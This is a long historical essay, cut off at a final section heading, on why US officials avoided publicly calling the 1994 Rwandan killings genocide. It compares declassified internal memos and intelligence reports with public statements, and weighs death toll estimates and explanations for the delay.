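# The United States' avoidance of the word "genocide" during Rwanda in 1994

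## The killing in Rwanda and the Genocide Convention

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government and army organised the killing of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The United States had no troops there, but its officials followed events and had to decide what to call them. State Department lawyers were discussing the word "genocide" by the end of April, and on 9 May the Defense Intelligence Agency used it in a secret report to describe what the Rwandan army was doing. In public, officials avoided it. On 21 May Secretary of State Warren Christopher gave them permission to say that "acts of genocide" had occurred, but he did not publicly call the killing genocide until 10 June, nine weeks after it began. These dates come from declassified papers that Ferroggiaro (2001) collected in *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* for the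 National Security Archive, a research group. The puzzle is why the government avoided for so long a word that its own staff were already using.

### Rwanda before April 1994

Rwandans belong to three groups: the Hutu, the Tutsi and the much smaller Twa. In *How Many Died in Rwanda?*, Verpoorten (2020) quotes local administrators' figures for 1987 that put the Hutu at about 89 per cent of the population and the Tutsi at just under 11 per cent. Belgium, the colonial power, had ruled through a Tutsi elite and hardened the division by issuing identity cards that stated each person's group. Hutu politicians overthrew that elite between 1959 and 1962, around the time of independence, and much of the Tutsi population fled. A United Nations census in 1964 counted 336,000 refugees in neighbouring countries, according to McDoom's *Contested counting* (2020). Juvénal Habyarimana, who ruled from 1973,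 kept the identity cards and introduced ethnic quotas for school places and government jobs.

Children of the refugees, most of them living in Uganda, formed the core of the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army that invaded in October 1990. Repeated ceasefires failed. Fighting resumed in February 1993 and, according to the United Nations' *Rwanda* (1996), interrupted peace talks hosted by Tanzania. The two sides signed the Arusha Accords on 4 August 1993. These promised a transitional government that would include the RPF and the opposition parties, a merger of the two armies, elections at the end of the transition, and a neutral international force to supervise the process. The agreement would end twenty years of one-party rule under Habyarimana, and extremists in the army and government bitterly opposed it.

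The international force became UNAMIR, the United Nations Assistance Mission for Rwanda, which the Security Council set up on 5 October 1993. The Canadian general Roméo Dallaire commanded the force, for which planners wanted 2,548 soldiers. According to an independent inquiry published by the United Nations in 1999, the Council gave the mission a narrower job than the Accords had provided for. It dropped a proposal that the troops help to recover illegal weapons, and asked them to contribute to security in the capital, Kigali. In November Dallaire sent New York draft rules that would have let the soldiers use force to stop ethnically motivated killings, but headquarters never formally answered. In January 1994 he reported that an informant inside the Interahamwe, the largest of the extremist militias, had been ordered to register every Tutsi in Kigali and suspected that the purpose was to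 exterminate them.

The question of whether killings of Tutsi amounted to genocide had come up before 1994. Waly Bacre Ndiaye, a UN investigator of unlawful executions, visited Rwanda in April 1993 and looked into earlier massacres of Tutsi. In a report published a week after the signing at Arusha, Ndiaye raised the possibility of genocide and cited the Genocide Convention. Ndiaye declined to pass judgment at that stage but wrote that the attackers had chosen the victims, overwhelmingly Tutsi, solely because of their ethnic group. The inquiry found that the main UN bodies seem to have largely ignored the report.

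### From the plane crash to July

On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane as it returned to Kigali from a regional meeting in Tanzania, killing him and Cyprien Ntaryamira, the president of Burundi. Ferroggiaro considers Hutu extremists the likely culprits. Within an hour the Presidential Guard, parts of the army and the militias had begun putting up roadblocks and killing people. They first targeted those who could have led a resistance: the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, the president of the constitutional court, leaders of two opposition parties, and the official who had negotiated the Accords. They also killed ten Belgian peacekeepers whom UNAMIR had sent to guard the prime minister. Belgium withdrew its contingent, and on 21 April the Security Council voted to withdraw all but a small part of the force. Meanwhile an interim government had taken office, and in mid-April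 its ministers met and extended the killing from Kigali to the rest of the country.

The killers were soldiers, policemen, young militiamen and many ordinary civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Leave None to Tell the Story*, the most detailed early investigation, describes a small elite that used state institutions to incite or force tens of thousands of Rwandans to take part.

The massacres took place during a war. The RPF had resumed its offensive after the crash, so reports seen from a distance mixed fighting at the front with massacres. The RPF also killed civilians. Robert Gersony, a UN consultant, estimated in 1994 that its troops had killed between 25,000 and 45,000 people from April to August. Human Rights Watch's *Numbers*, a chapter of the same investigation, accepts that the RPF committed massacres but adds that Gersony's figure probably includes some combat deaths and that the data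 are too thin to correct it.

French troops entered on 22 June with the Security Council's approval and set up a protected zone in the south-west. They saved tens of thousands of Tutsi but also gave many of the organisers a safe way out. The RPF's victory ended the killing. The RPF took Kigali on 4 July. By 19 July the interim government had fled to Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the RPF had installed a new one.

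### How many people died

Most accounts put the death toll at 800,000, as does the United Nations inquiry. A UN expert had earlier reached the same number, but Human Rights Watch points out that this estimate covered everyone who died between April and July, whatever the cause. In December 1994 a UN commission reported the murder of some 500,000 unarmed civilians, but acknowledged that other reliable estimates came close to a million. Rwanda's new government at first spoke of more than two million, according to the website of the Review of African Political Economy. In 2000 the government counted 1,074,017 victims, about 94 per cent of them Tutsi.

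Scholars mostly estimate the number of Tutsi killed by subtracting the number who survived from an estimate of how many lived in Rwanda just before the killing. The table lists the main estimates, including those by the historian Gérard Prunier and the political scientists Christian Davenport and Allan Stam.

| Estimate by | Tutsi in Rwanda beforehand | Tutsi survivors | Tutsi killed |
|---|---|---|---|
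| Davenport and Stam | 506,000 | 130,000–300,000 | 206,000–376,000 |
| McDoom | 800,000 | 278,000–309,000 | 491,000–522,000 |
| Human Rights Watch | 657,000 | 150,000 | 507,000 |
| Verpoorten | 812,000 | 150,000–250,000 | 562,000–662,000 |
| Prunier | 12% of the population | 130,000 | 800,000–850,000 |
| Rwandan government | (direct count of victims) | | 1,006,031 |

Most of the disagreement is about the first column. The 1991 national census found that 8.4 per cent of Rwandans were Tutsi. Local officials, who knew each household, had been recording nearly 11 per cent, presumably because it was harder for Tutsi to pass as Hutu with neighbours than with census takers. McDoom and Verpoorten both start from the local figures, which seems the sounder choice, and differ mainly over how many people survived.

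McDoom also has a good argument against each end of the range. If a million Tutsi died and some 300,000 survived, Tutsi would have made up almost 18 per cent of Rwandans in 1994. That is slightly more than in colonial times, which is incompatible with the Tutsi exodus around independence. Davenport and Stam's starting figure for the Tutsi population is lower than the 597,000 counted in the 1991 census, which was probably an undercount. The best-supported toll is therefore roughly 490,000 to 660,000 Tutsi, or between three fifths and four fifths of all the Tutsi in the country. This excludes Hutu victims, whom nobody has counted reliably.

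### What the Convention defines

The lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944 in response to the Nazi occupation of Europe. On 9 December 1948, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, which made genocide a crime. Three of its articles matter for what happened in Washington in 1994.

Article II contains the definition, which has two parts. The first part is a list of five acts:

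- killing members of a group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group physically
- imposing measures to prevent births within it
- forcibly transferring its children to another group

The second part is intent. A listed act is genocide only if the person who commits it means to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such".

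Both parts of the definition have to be present. A soldier who shells a town to capture it may kill thousands of people of one ethnicity, and that may be a war crime, but it is not genocide unless the aim was to destroy the group. The article sets no minimum number of dead, so an observer can apply the word before the toll is known. It protects only the kinds of groups it lists, and political groups are not among them. Uwilingiyimana was a Hutu and a member of an opposition party, and a plan to kill only such people would not have met the definition, however many of them died. This made the first days hard to classify for anyone who knew only the names of the prominent victims. It stopped being a serious difficulty once militias were killing Tutsi villagers, including children, who had little or no involvement in politics.

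In Article I of the Genocide Convention, the parties confirm that genocide, in peace or in war, is a crime under international law "which they undertake to prevent and to ...". How much the words "undertake to prevent" require, and of whom, has long been disputed.

Under Article VIII, any party "may call upon the competent organs of the United Nations", in practice chiefly the Security Council, to take whatever action under the UN Charter those organs think appropriate to prevent and suppress "acts of genocide". The article does not require parties to make this request.

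### How the United States joined

The United States signed the treaty early but took forty years to ratify it. President Truman asked the Senate for its consent in 1949. The Senate withheld it for 37 years on the grounds that the treaty was unconstitutional, gave away sovereignty and would hand the Soviet Union a political windfall. Rosenthal (1986), in *Senate Ratifies Genocide Convention*, calls these grounds questionable. Senator William Proxmire spoke in favour of the treaty every day the Senate sat from 1967 onwards. The Senate approved it on 19 February 1986 by 83 votes to 11.

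The Senate made its consent conditional on a law to put the treaty into effect at home, since Article V obliges the parties to provide penalties. President Reagan signed that law, the Genocide Convention Implementation Act, on 4 November 1988 and described its provisions in his signing remarks (Reagan Library, 1988). A US national, or anyone in the United States, who kills members of a protected group with the specific intent of destroying it "in whole or in substantial part" can go to prison for life. Lesser acts carry up to twenty years and a fine of up to a million dollars. The word "substantial" is an American addition, and the act defines a substantial part as one so large that its loss would destroy the group as a viable entity within the nation.

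The United States deposited its ratification on 25 November 1988, and the Convention bound it from 23 February 1989 under the treaty's ninety-day rule. It attached five understandings and two reservations. One reservation requires the United States' specific consent in each case before anyone can take it to the International Court of Justice over the treaty. Under the other, nothing in the treaty requires or authorises action forbidden by the US Constitution as the United States interprets it. Britain objected to both. *British Objection to U.S. Genocide Reservations* (Crook, 1990), a State Department legal memorandum, quotes Britain's complaint that the second reservation "creates uncertainty as to the extent of the obligations" the United States was prepared to assume. When the killing began in Rwanda, the United States had been a party for just over five years.

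### "Genocide" and "acts of genocide"

Under Article II of the Convention, "acts of genocide," the phrase Christopher approved in May 1994, is no weaker than "genocide." The article defines genocide as certain acts done with a certain intent, so anyone who accepts that acts of genocide have taken place has accepted both the acts and the intent. Article VIII also uses the longer phrase, with no sign that it means something less.

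To an ordinary listener, "acts of genocide" sounds like a weaker claim than "genocide". An official who called the killing in Rwanda in 1994 "genocide" would be saying that, taken together, it was an attempt to destroy the Tutsi. "Acts of genocide" refers to separate incidents, so it allows that some people in some places committed genocide while the rest of the killing was civil war, revenge or chaos. Some of the violence seemed to fit that reading, because soldiers were dying in battle, the RPF was killing Hutu civilians, and militiamen were killing Hutu opponents of the government. State Department officials evidently saw the difference. Ferroggiaro notes that staff asked on 16 May for approval to say that "genocide has occurred", and five days later Christopher approved the wording "acts of genocide" instead.

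The choice between two phrases with the same legal definition took up the Secretary of State's time probably because some officials feared that a finding of genocide would commit the government to act. That fear made "genocide" a duty-triggering label, an official name for an event that creates a duty to act when it is used. The duty may come from law or policy, or exist only in the belief of the people who use the name.

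## What US officials said and what their own documents said, April to June 1994

When the killing in Rwanda began, the State Department already had a way of avoiding the word "genocide". It had developed this during the war in Bosnia, where Serb forces were killing and expelling Muslims. In April 1993 a congressman, Frank McCloskey, asked Secretary of State Christopher for a yes-or-no answer on whether this was genocide. The official who handled Bosnia drafted a reply accepting that some of the Serbs' actions met the international definition, but senior staff consulted Christopher and refused to approve it. According to *By Any Other Name*, a study for the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (Buchwald and Keith, 2019), staff then looked for wording that Christopher would accept, and in October he approved "acts of genocide". He withdrew his approval when McCloskey publicly called on him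 to resign, and Congress did not receive the new wording until mid-November. After that, it was the department's usual phrase for Bosnia.

### The first two weeks

The small US embassy in Kigali had no CIA representative or defence attaché. Ferroggiaro (2004), in *The U.S. and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994*, a second collection of declassified papers, names Ambassador David Rawson and his deputy, Joyce Leader, as Washington's main sources of information there. According to the timeline in Frontline's television documentary *Ghosts of Rwanda*, Leader told Washington on 7 April, the first full day of killing, that this was genocide as well as political murder. The timeline does not quote her message, so she may have described genocide without using the word. Her later account is consistent with the timeline. Lynch (2015), a reporter for *Foreign Policy*, quotes her telling a meeting of former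 officials in 2014 that "a systematic killing of Tutsi was taking place in neighborhoods" and that this had been clear at the time.

President Clinton's public statement that day opened with his shock and sadness at the deaths of Habyarimana and Ntaryamira in the plane crash (White House, *Statement by the President*, 1994).

When the US embassy closed on 10 April, the United States lost its only observers on the ground, but it still had other sources. Several Western embassies stayed open for a time and shared what they learned, the Red Cross never left, and US satellites photographed the country from the second half of April. In talking points of 11 April, Pentagon specialists on Africa predicted that hundreds of thousands of people would die if the peace process failed.

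David Scheffer, an aide to Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador to the United Nations, recalled in his memoirs a meeting on 12 April where officials agreed that "acts of genocide" seemed to be unfolding in Rwanda but were not ready to conclude that "genocide" was. Scheffer told them that the public would see no meaningful difference. He wrote the memoirs years later, so they are weak evidence for the exact words used. But if his account is right, officials were distinguishing between the two terms six days after the crash and more than five weeks before Christopher authorised the distinction.

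On 22 April, after Human Rights Watch urged it to do so, the White House issued a statement that named four Rwandan military leaders and called on them to "end the violence". The statement shows that officials had a good idea of who commanded the killers, but "violence" could equally have described the fighting between the army and the RPF.

### "Genocide" in the intelligence reports

The earliest surviving US document that plainly uses the word "genocide" is the 23 April issue of the CIA's National Intelligence Daily, a classified newspaper that went to several hundred policymakers six days a week. Its analysts thought that the RPF might negotiate with Rwandan military or party leaders "in an effort to stop the genocide, which relief workers say is spreading south". Relief workers were the source for the direction of the killing, but the word "genocide" was the analysts' own. They offered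 no argument for it and applied no legal test, which suggests that they did not expect it to surprise their readers. Other issues of the Daily used the word "killing" instead or dealt mostly with the fighting.

Three days later, on 26 April, the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research titled the Rwanda item in its morning summary "Genocide and Partition". The summary went to Christopher, his assistant secretaries and a few other senior officials, including Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser. The bureau's analysts cited Red Cross estimates that at least 100,000 people were dead and that the toll could be 500,000, and added that "the butchery shows no sign of ending". The CIA's Daily gave the same range that morning. Its analysts wrote that most of the dead were Tutsi, and that eyewitness accounts from places where nearly all the Tutsi had died supported the higher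 figure.

These reports covered the scale of the killing and who the victims were. The legal definition of genocide also requires intent, which is harder to establish, and by 26 April officials had evidence on that too. That day State Department officials met Rwanda's ambassador in Washington, Aloys Uwimana, and challenged him to stop the massacres. Uwimana answered that the population was killing spontaneously. Rawson, who had left Kigali two weeks earlier, replied that high-level officials were ordering the population to kill. Ferroggiaro notes that Rawson drew on intelligence as well as what he had seen.

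On 28 April a reporter asked the State Department's spokeswoman, Christine Shelly, whether what was happening could be genocide. Shelly said that the term had "a very precise legal meaning, although it's not strictly a legal determination", and that the department had to know as much as possible about the facts before using it. The news programme Democracy Now! rebroadcast these remarks in *Refusing to Call It Genocide*. Frontline quotes another part of her answer, that the department would need "a very careful study". In another clip rebroadcast by Democracy Now!, a reporter asks Albright why governments would not invoke the Genocide Convention, and she replies that it had become "a legal definitional thing, unfortunately".

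On the day that Shelly spoke, department staff wrote an internal memo titled "Rwanda: Is it 'genocide' within the meaning of the 1948 Genocide Convention?" They warned that using the word "can increase the political expectation" that the government will "do something". For that reason, they explained, the Secretary had personally made the decisions on whether to use it for the former Yugoslavia.

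Shelly's caution was partly justified, because intent is hard to prove and the department's lawyers did not finish a written analysis for another two and a half weeks. But she attributed the delay to gathering facts and did not mention that her department's own intelligence bureau had used "genocide" in a headline two days before, or that colleagues were writing that day about the political expectations that came with the word.

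### The Security Council statement of 30 April

The Security Council took up the same question that weekend. The Czech ambassador, Karel Kovanda, distrusted the UN secretariat's account of events and had sought information from human rights groups. On 30 April he proposed a draft statement that called the killing genocide. Human Rights Watch's *Acknowledging Genocide* describes the eight-hour argument that followed. Rwanda's government held one of the Council's temporary seats, and its delegate tried to delay and weaken the text. China and Nigeria reportedly opposed the word. France tried to play down the interim government's responsibility, and the British delegate at first dismissed the draft as laughable, or something close to it. The US delegation supported a fairly strong statement, as long as it did not include the word "genocide".

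Statements of this kind need the agreement of every member. Colin Keating of New Zealand, whose month as president of the Council ended at midnight, threatened to open the meeting to the public, which would have exposed each delegation's position. The members then compromised on a statement recalling that the "killing of members of an ethnic group" with the intent to destroy that group "in whole or in part" was a crime punishable under international law.

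This repeats most of Article II of the Convention, including the act, the protected group and the intent. It lacks only the phrase "as such" and the name of the crime. A lawyer could identify the offence immediately, but someone who heard the statement on the news would probably not have connected it with genocide. The delegates also recalled the rule in a statement about Rwanda while avoiding saying directly that the crime was taking place there.

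Clinton addressed Rwandans by radio the same day. He spoke for a minute and said he hoped they would recognise their common bonds of humanity.

The United States was not alone in avoiding the word. According to Human Rights Watch, UN officials discouraged its use and apparently cautioned Dallaire against it. Willy Claes, the Belgian foreign minister, used it in public and then corrected himself: "We are not using that word, but that's what it is." But more leaders were starting to use it. The Pope spoke of genocide on 27 April, and the UN secretary-general did so a few days later. The French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, and representatives at a European Union meeting followed about two weeks after that.

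### The Pentagon paper of 1 May

The most quoted document of the episode is a discussion paper that the Defense Department's Africa office wrote on 1 May for a meeting of the staff who handled Rwanda from day to day. Ferroggiaro describes it as full of cautions against committing the United States to action. The office advised colleagues to be careful on the subject of genocide. It wrote that State Department lawyers had been worried the day before because a "Genocide finding could commit USG" (the US government) to "do something".

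The sentence circulates in two versions. Ferroggiaro writes that a finding could commit the government to "do something", while Frontline's timeline has "actually 'do something'". The longer wording also appears in a 2011 National Security Archive notice, reproduced in Links' *Rwanda/Darfur* (2011), and in the memoirs of John Shattuck, the State Department's head of human rights in 1994, so the original probably contains "actually". The word makes the sentence sound more cynical but does not change its meaning.

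The Pentagon paper proves less than its fame suggests, because Pentagon staff were reporting the worries of State Department lawyers at second hand. "Yesterday" was 30 April, the day of the Security Council debate. The State Department memo of 28 April had also used the words "do something", but it was about political expectation. The Pentagon paper describes a possible commitment, which sounds much more like a legal duty. Together, the two documents are good evidence that officials in both departments were weighing the consequences of the word by the end of April, but the Pentagon paper does little to show that any lawyer had advised that the word created a duty.

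### From the Defense Intelligence Agency report to the legal analysis

The Defense Intelligence Agency's report of 9 May was mainly about the RPF's military offensive, but it distinguished the war from the massacres, which US officials often failed to do in public. It said that the Presidential Guard had begun the "systematic execution of prominent Tutsi and moderate Hutu" almost immediately after the crash, and that high-level officials of the interim government were directing the violence. It described the army's aim as a genocide to destroy "the leadership of the Tutsi community". This was an understatement, since by then the killers had been attacking ordinary Tutsi families for a month.

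On the same day, Shattuck, just back from the region, reported to the acting Secretary of State that Rwanda was "a human rights catastrophe of the greatest magnitude". He recommended a larger UN force with a new mission and an international inquiry into who was responsible. He also doubted that a ceasefire, the main aim of US diplomacy, would end all the killing.

By this time outsiders were asking the US government to call the massacres genocide. The US Committee for Refugees called for a formal declaration on 3 May. The Vatican asked the government to join a public statement to the same effect. Alison Des Forges, a historian who worked with Human Rights Watch, told a House subcommittee early that month that it was genocide, but that if members had to choose between saying the word and saving lives, she was for saving lives.

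None of these requests forced an answer, but then Canada proposed a special session of the UN Commission on Human Rights, to open in Geneva on 24 May. Other delegations were bound to propose a resolution that mentioned genocide, so the State Department had to decide what its diplomats would vote for. On 13 May the US mission in Geneva cabled Washington for "prompt guidance" on whether it could apply the label.

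Joan Donoghue, the department's assistant legal adviser for African affairs, drafted the legal analysis on 16 May. She split the Convention's definition into three requirements and compared each with the reports from Rwanda. Origins' *Sources Template*, a set of extracts for teaching, reproduces the main passages of the analysis.

1. *Had anyone committed the listed acts?* There was little question of it, Donoghue wrote. Humanitarian organisations estimated that the killings had claimed between 200,000 and 500,000 lives since 6 April.
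2. *Were the victims members of a protected group?* Donoghue found this requirement "clearly satisfied". Most of the dead were Tutsi civilians, including women and children, and the Tutsi were an ethnic group. She noted that moderate Hutu had died too, and that members of both groups had died in battle.
3. *Did the killers intend to destroy the group?* Here she was more careful. It appeared that they did, because at least some of the acts had "apparently been committed with the requisite intent". Witnesses had reported systematic executions in villages, schools, hospitals and churches. Militiamen with machetes had attacked many people because they were Tutsi, looked Tutsi or supported Tutsi.

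Donoghue added that an accurate count of the dead was not critical to the conclusion. This removed one possible reason for waiting, because the death toll was what Washington knew least about.

In law, "acts of genocide" means the same as "genocide", so her "at least some" gave no legal basis for using only the first phrase. The legal adviser's final text, which went to Christopher a few days later, was firmer. It found a "strong basis" for concluding that the killers had the necessary intent. It also found that the part of the Tutsi population under attack "can readily be considered substantial", as the American version of the definition required.

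The department's intelligence bureau prepared a companion memo around 18 May. Its head, Toby Gati, reported "substantial, circumstantial evidence" implicating senior government and military officials in widespread and systematic killing, but wrote that the RPF did not appear to have committed genocidal atrocities. Gati's analysts could not confirm reports that Hutu leaders had drawn up lists of people to kill, but noted that soldiers had reportedly consulted lists and addresses while carrying out executions.

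The State Department's mid-May memo repeated the range of 200,000 to 500,000 dead but called the upper figure exaggerated, while admitting that no data were available. Three weeks earlier, in April, the CIA's analysts had found eyewitness support for that figure. The State Department's analysts did not treat their lower estimate as a reason to doubt that the killing was genocide.

The Security Council voted on 17 May to send a larger UNAMIR force of about 5,500 troops and to impose an arms embargo. As in April, members took wording from the Genocide Convention and stated that such crimes were punishable under international law, but did not use the word "genocide". This time they also criticised the mass media's role in inciting the violence. The vote could have taken place on 13 May, but the US delegation announced that day that it had no instructions.

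### The memo "Has Genocide Occurred in Rwanda?"

Donoghue and Gati wrote their papers in preparation for a decision by Christopher. Shattuck, the heads of the Africa and international organisations bureaus, and the department's chief lawyer, Conrad Harper, sent him a memo asking him to approve the use of the word "genocide". Buchwald and Keith date the final version to 20 May, while Ferroggiaro dates the memo and Christopher's approval to 21 May. The memo appears to be the only publicly released one in which officials asked a Secretary of State for such approval.

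"Has Genocide Occurred in Rwanda?" asked Christopher to authorize certain wording, not to determine that genocide had occurred. It requested permission for State Department officials to say in public that "acts of genocide have occurred", and for delegations at international meetings, including the one in Geneva, to support resolutions stating that "genocide" had occurred. Christopher approved both requests, so American diplomats in Geneva could vote for wording that department spokespeople were not authorized to use.

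The four officials argued that agreeing to some form of the word "genocide" would let the United States press for a strong resolution that condemned the violence and called for action. It would also match the language the department was already using for Bosnia. If officials kept avoiding the word, they said, their credibility would suffer with human rights groups and the public, who might ask how much evidence the government could reasonably require.

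Christopher's advisers also told him that a finding that genocide had occurred would not have "any particular legal consequences" for the United States. As they read the treaty, neither wording created a legal obligation. Alan Kreczko of the National Security Council staff gave colleagues the same advice on 26 May, in an email in the Clinton Library's *Rwanda II, 1994* file. Christopher had his advisers' view when he chose the narrower phrase for public use.

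On 16 May staff had asked for approval to say simply that "genocide has occurred". No released document explains why they dropped that wording, and Buchwald and Keith, who interviewed former officials, call the sequence of events unclear. The officials settled their differences before producing the final memo, so it contains the compromise but not the argument that led to it. The papers do rule out some explanations. The lawyers' conclusions did not weaken during the week, and the intelligence bureau's memo supported them. Fear of a legal duty would have contradicted the memo's own advice. The only reason in the papers for preferring "acts of genocide" to "genocide" is consistency with Bosnia, which mostly raises the question of why Christopher had turned down stronger wording there in 1993. The remaining possible explanations are political motives.

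Shattuck had signed the memo, but he later called the choice of phrase a low point and wrote that he was "sickened by this debate over terminology".

### Geneva, 24 and 25 May

The department began to retreat from the authorisation almost immediately. On 24 May it sent instructions to the delegation in Geneva. Delegates could accept wording that described some of the killings as genocide, but not wording that described all of them that way, and they were not to agree that any specific incident was genocide. In their own remarks they were to speak of "possible acts of genocide" and explain that the United States was waiting for a new UN investigator to report before it decided whether such acts had taken place. Christopher had already decided that question three days earlier. Buchwald and Keith point out that neither his authorisation nor the analysis behind it required this hedging.

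The delegates seem to have gone a little further than their instructions. Ferroggiaro records that they acknowledged "acts of genocide" had occurred. On 25 May, the Commission as a whole concluded only that genocide might have occurred, and ordered an investigation.

On 26 May the State Department said that whether genocide was taking place was "under very active consideration". This is the clearest mismatch between the public and private records. On 28 April Shelly could truthfully say that the lawyers had not finished their work. By 26 May the lawyers had found that all three parts of the definition were met, the intelligence bureau had supplied supporting evidence, and the Secretary had acted on the lawyers' papers, so the department had only to decide how much of this to say publicly.

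### 10 June

In a front-page article on 10 June, Douglas Jehl of the *New York Times* revealed that the administration had instructed its spokesmen not to describe the deaths in Rwanda as genocide, although some senior officials believed they were. The State Department and the National Security Council had drafted guidance that allowed spokesmen to say only that "acts of genocide may have occurred". This was weaker than the wording Christopher had approved in May, that such acts *had* occurred.

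Shelly dropped the "may" when she spoke to reporters that day, saying there was "every reason to believe that acts of genocide have occurred". Alan Elsner of Reuters then asked how many acts of genocide it took to make genocide, and Shelly replied that she was not in a position to answer. Elsner asked whether she had specific guidance never to use "genocide" by itself and always to put "acts of" in front of it. She acknowledged that she had guidance and that the department was trying to use certain "formulations" consistently.

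Later accounts are often vague about the date of this exchange. Democracy Now! places it only in June 1994, but Buchwald and Keith cite the State Department's transcript of its 10 June briefing. Elsner was therefore asking about an instruction that readers of the *New York Times* had learned of that morning. A guest on the Democracy Now! programme said that officials had publicly acknowledged acts of genocide by the end of April and genocide by early May, but the documents contradict both dates.

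In Istanbul that evening, a reporter asked Christopher whether the events in Rwanda were genocide. He first used the usual phrase, "acts of genocide", which he described as the correct legal term. He then added, grudgingly, that if there was "any particular magic in calling it genocide", he had "no hesitancy in saying that". His staff were slow to treat this as a change of policy. On 13 June, when reporters asked which group was committing acts of genocide against which, a spokesperson still referred them to the UN investigator.

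Guidance for officials on 16 June gave a new reason for using the phrase "acts of genocide", which was that it stressed the responsibility of individuals. But the guidance also said there was "no legal significance" in using the phrase instead of "genocide". Christopher went back to "acts of genocide" in a speech on 27 June. At a Senate hearing on 30 June, he testified without qualification that there had been genocide in Rwanda and in Bosnia.

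### The length of the delay

The table pairs each private finding with a public statement from about the same time. It also shows the number of days until Christopher's concession on 10 June, and that number multiplied by 8,000, the daily death toll Frontline uses in its timeline.

| In private | In public | Days to 10 June | Deaths at 8,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April: embassy deputy reports genocide | 7 April: Clinton mourns the two presidents | 64 | 512,000 |
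| 23 April: CIA daily refers to "the genocide" | 22 April: White House asks four commanders to end "the violence" | 48 | 384,000 |
| 26 April: State Department summary carries the headline "Genocide and Partition" | 28 April: Shelly says the department needs more facts | 45 | 360,000 |
| 9 May: Defense Intelligence Agency describes the army's aim as genocide | 17 May: Security Council uses the Convention's language without the word | 32 | 256,000 |
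| 16 May: Donoghue finds the definition met | 24 May: US delegates in Geneva have instructions to say "possible acts of genocide" | 25 | 200,000 |
| 21 May: Christopher authorises "acts of genocide" | 26 May: question "under very active consideration" | 20 | 160,000 |

The last column gives only a rough idea of scale. Frontline calculated its rate by spreading 800,000 deaths evenly over 100 days. Doing the same with the best-supported toll of 490,000 to 660,000 Tutsi gives a lower rate of 4,900 to 6,600 deaths a day. At that rate, 235,000 to 317,000 Tutsi would have died in the 48 days after the CIA's report of 23 April, and 98,000 to 132,000 in the 20 days after Christopher's authorisation.

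The killing was probably faster in the early weeks. On 29 April the UN secretary-general cited estimates of 200,000 dead in about three weeks, or nearly 9,000 a day. If those estimates were right and the final toll was in the lower range, the rate must have dropped later, and fewer people died in May and June than an even spread implies. All these figures cover deaths that occurred while officials were avoiding the word "genocide", and they don't show how many people would have lived if officials had used it.

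For the first 28 of the 48 days between the CIA's report and Christopher's concession, the government had no official position, and its spokespeople could say with some truth that it was still studying the facts. US officials have since acknowledged that this stage took far longer than any real uncertainty about the evidence could justify. By the start of the remaining 20 days, the lawyers had reached their conclusion and Christopher had approved wording based on it, but he did not say "genocide" in public until a newspaper had printed the instruction to avoid it.

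## Three explanations of why officials avoided the word

Journalists, historians and former officials explain the avoidance in three ways. Some say officials feared the word would force or shame the government into acting. Others think the government had already decided to stay out of Rwanda and that its language followed from that decision. Many of the diplomats involved say they were being careful for ordinary reasons: lawyers had to study a legal term, the word had to be used consistently with how it was used for Bosnia, and a mediator should not take sides.

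### Fear of what the word would require

In *Bystanders to Genocide*, an *Atlantic Monthly* article, the journalist Samantha Power (2001) made the best-known case that officials were afraid of the word. She concluded from sixty interviews with officials of the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council that they shunned "genocide" for "fear of being obliged to act".

She writes that officials feared the Genocide Convention would oblige the United States to act once it used the word. They also feared that naming the crime and then doing nothing would damage the country's credibility. Legal advice could settle the first fear, but no one could assure officials that the public would not be angry if the government did nothing.

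Power's main written evidence for the legal worry is the Pentagon paper of 1 May. She supports the political explanation with a story about Susan Rice, then a junior member of the National Security Council staff. At a teleconference in late April, Rice reportedly asked what would happen in November's congressional elections if the administration used the word and was "seen as doing nothing". Tony Marley, a military adviser at the State Department, told Power that his colleagues could believe people wondered about this but not that anyone would say it aloud. Rice said that she did not remember the incident and that the remark, if she had made it, was "completely inappropriate". The story rests on memories several years old, but it fits the State Department memo of 28 April, which also includes a concern about political expectations.

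In a talk published as the Carnegie Council's *A Problem from Hell* (2002), Power added that senior officials had misread the treaty as requiring military intervention. In her view, they could have satisfied it with much less, such as threatening prosecutions, freezing assets or jamming the radio station that was directing the killers.

Alison Des Forges, the main author of Human Rights Watch's investigation, made the same charge against several governments. In *Ignoring Genocide*, a chapter of that work, she wrote that leaders avoided the term as if this "could eliminate the obligation to confront the crime". They treated the extermination as a sad result of the war and put their effort into a ceasefire. Power makes the related point that believing they were watching a war let officials feel that staying out was decent, because war, though tragic, did not oblige outsiders to act.

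Diplomats from other countries have supported this account. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Inside the UN Security Council, April – July 1994* is the transcript of a June 2014 meeting at which former ambassadors, generals and officials reviewed the record. Karel Kovanda, the former Czech ambassador, said there that a government that identifies genocide has to act or violate the Convention, and that the United States was not ready to intervene. Ibrahim Gambari, who had represented Nigeria, said that the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, avoided the word because he knew it carried an obligation that the great powers would not meet.

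Fear of legal consequences cannot explain the whole period. By 21 May Christopher's advisers had told him that using the word had no particular legal consequences, yet the State Department kept hedging until 10 June. Only the fear of embarrassment can explain those last weeks.

People who wanted action avoided the word too. Power herself said in 2002 that many of those who cared most feared exaggerating, and being left out of the next meeting, if the killing turned out not to be genocide. Human Rights Watch, which had excellent sources in Rwanda, did not call for the word's use until 19 April. Its staff were not trying to escape a duty to intervene, so avoiding the word in the first two weeks is weak evidence of that motive.

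The American position at the Security Council was also less clear than the theory suggests. Kovanda's draft statement of 28 April called the killings "an act of genocide". David Scheffer, a former aide to Albright, pointed out in 2014 that the cables from that day do not show the United States opposing the word. The transcript's editors add that the non-aligned members, including Rwanda's own government, insisted on removing it. Des Forges had reported that the American delegation wanted a strong statement without the word. She may still be right, because the lack of recorded opposition does not mean the United States supported the word, but Washington probably had no firm rule on using it that week.

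### A decision to stay out that came first

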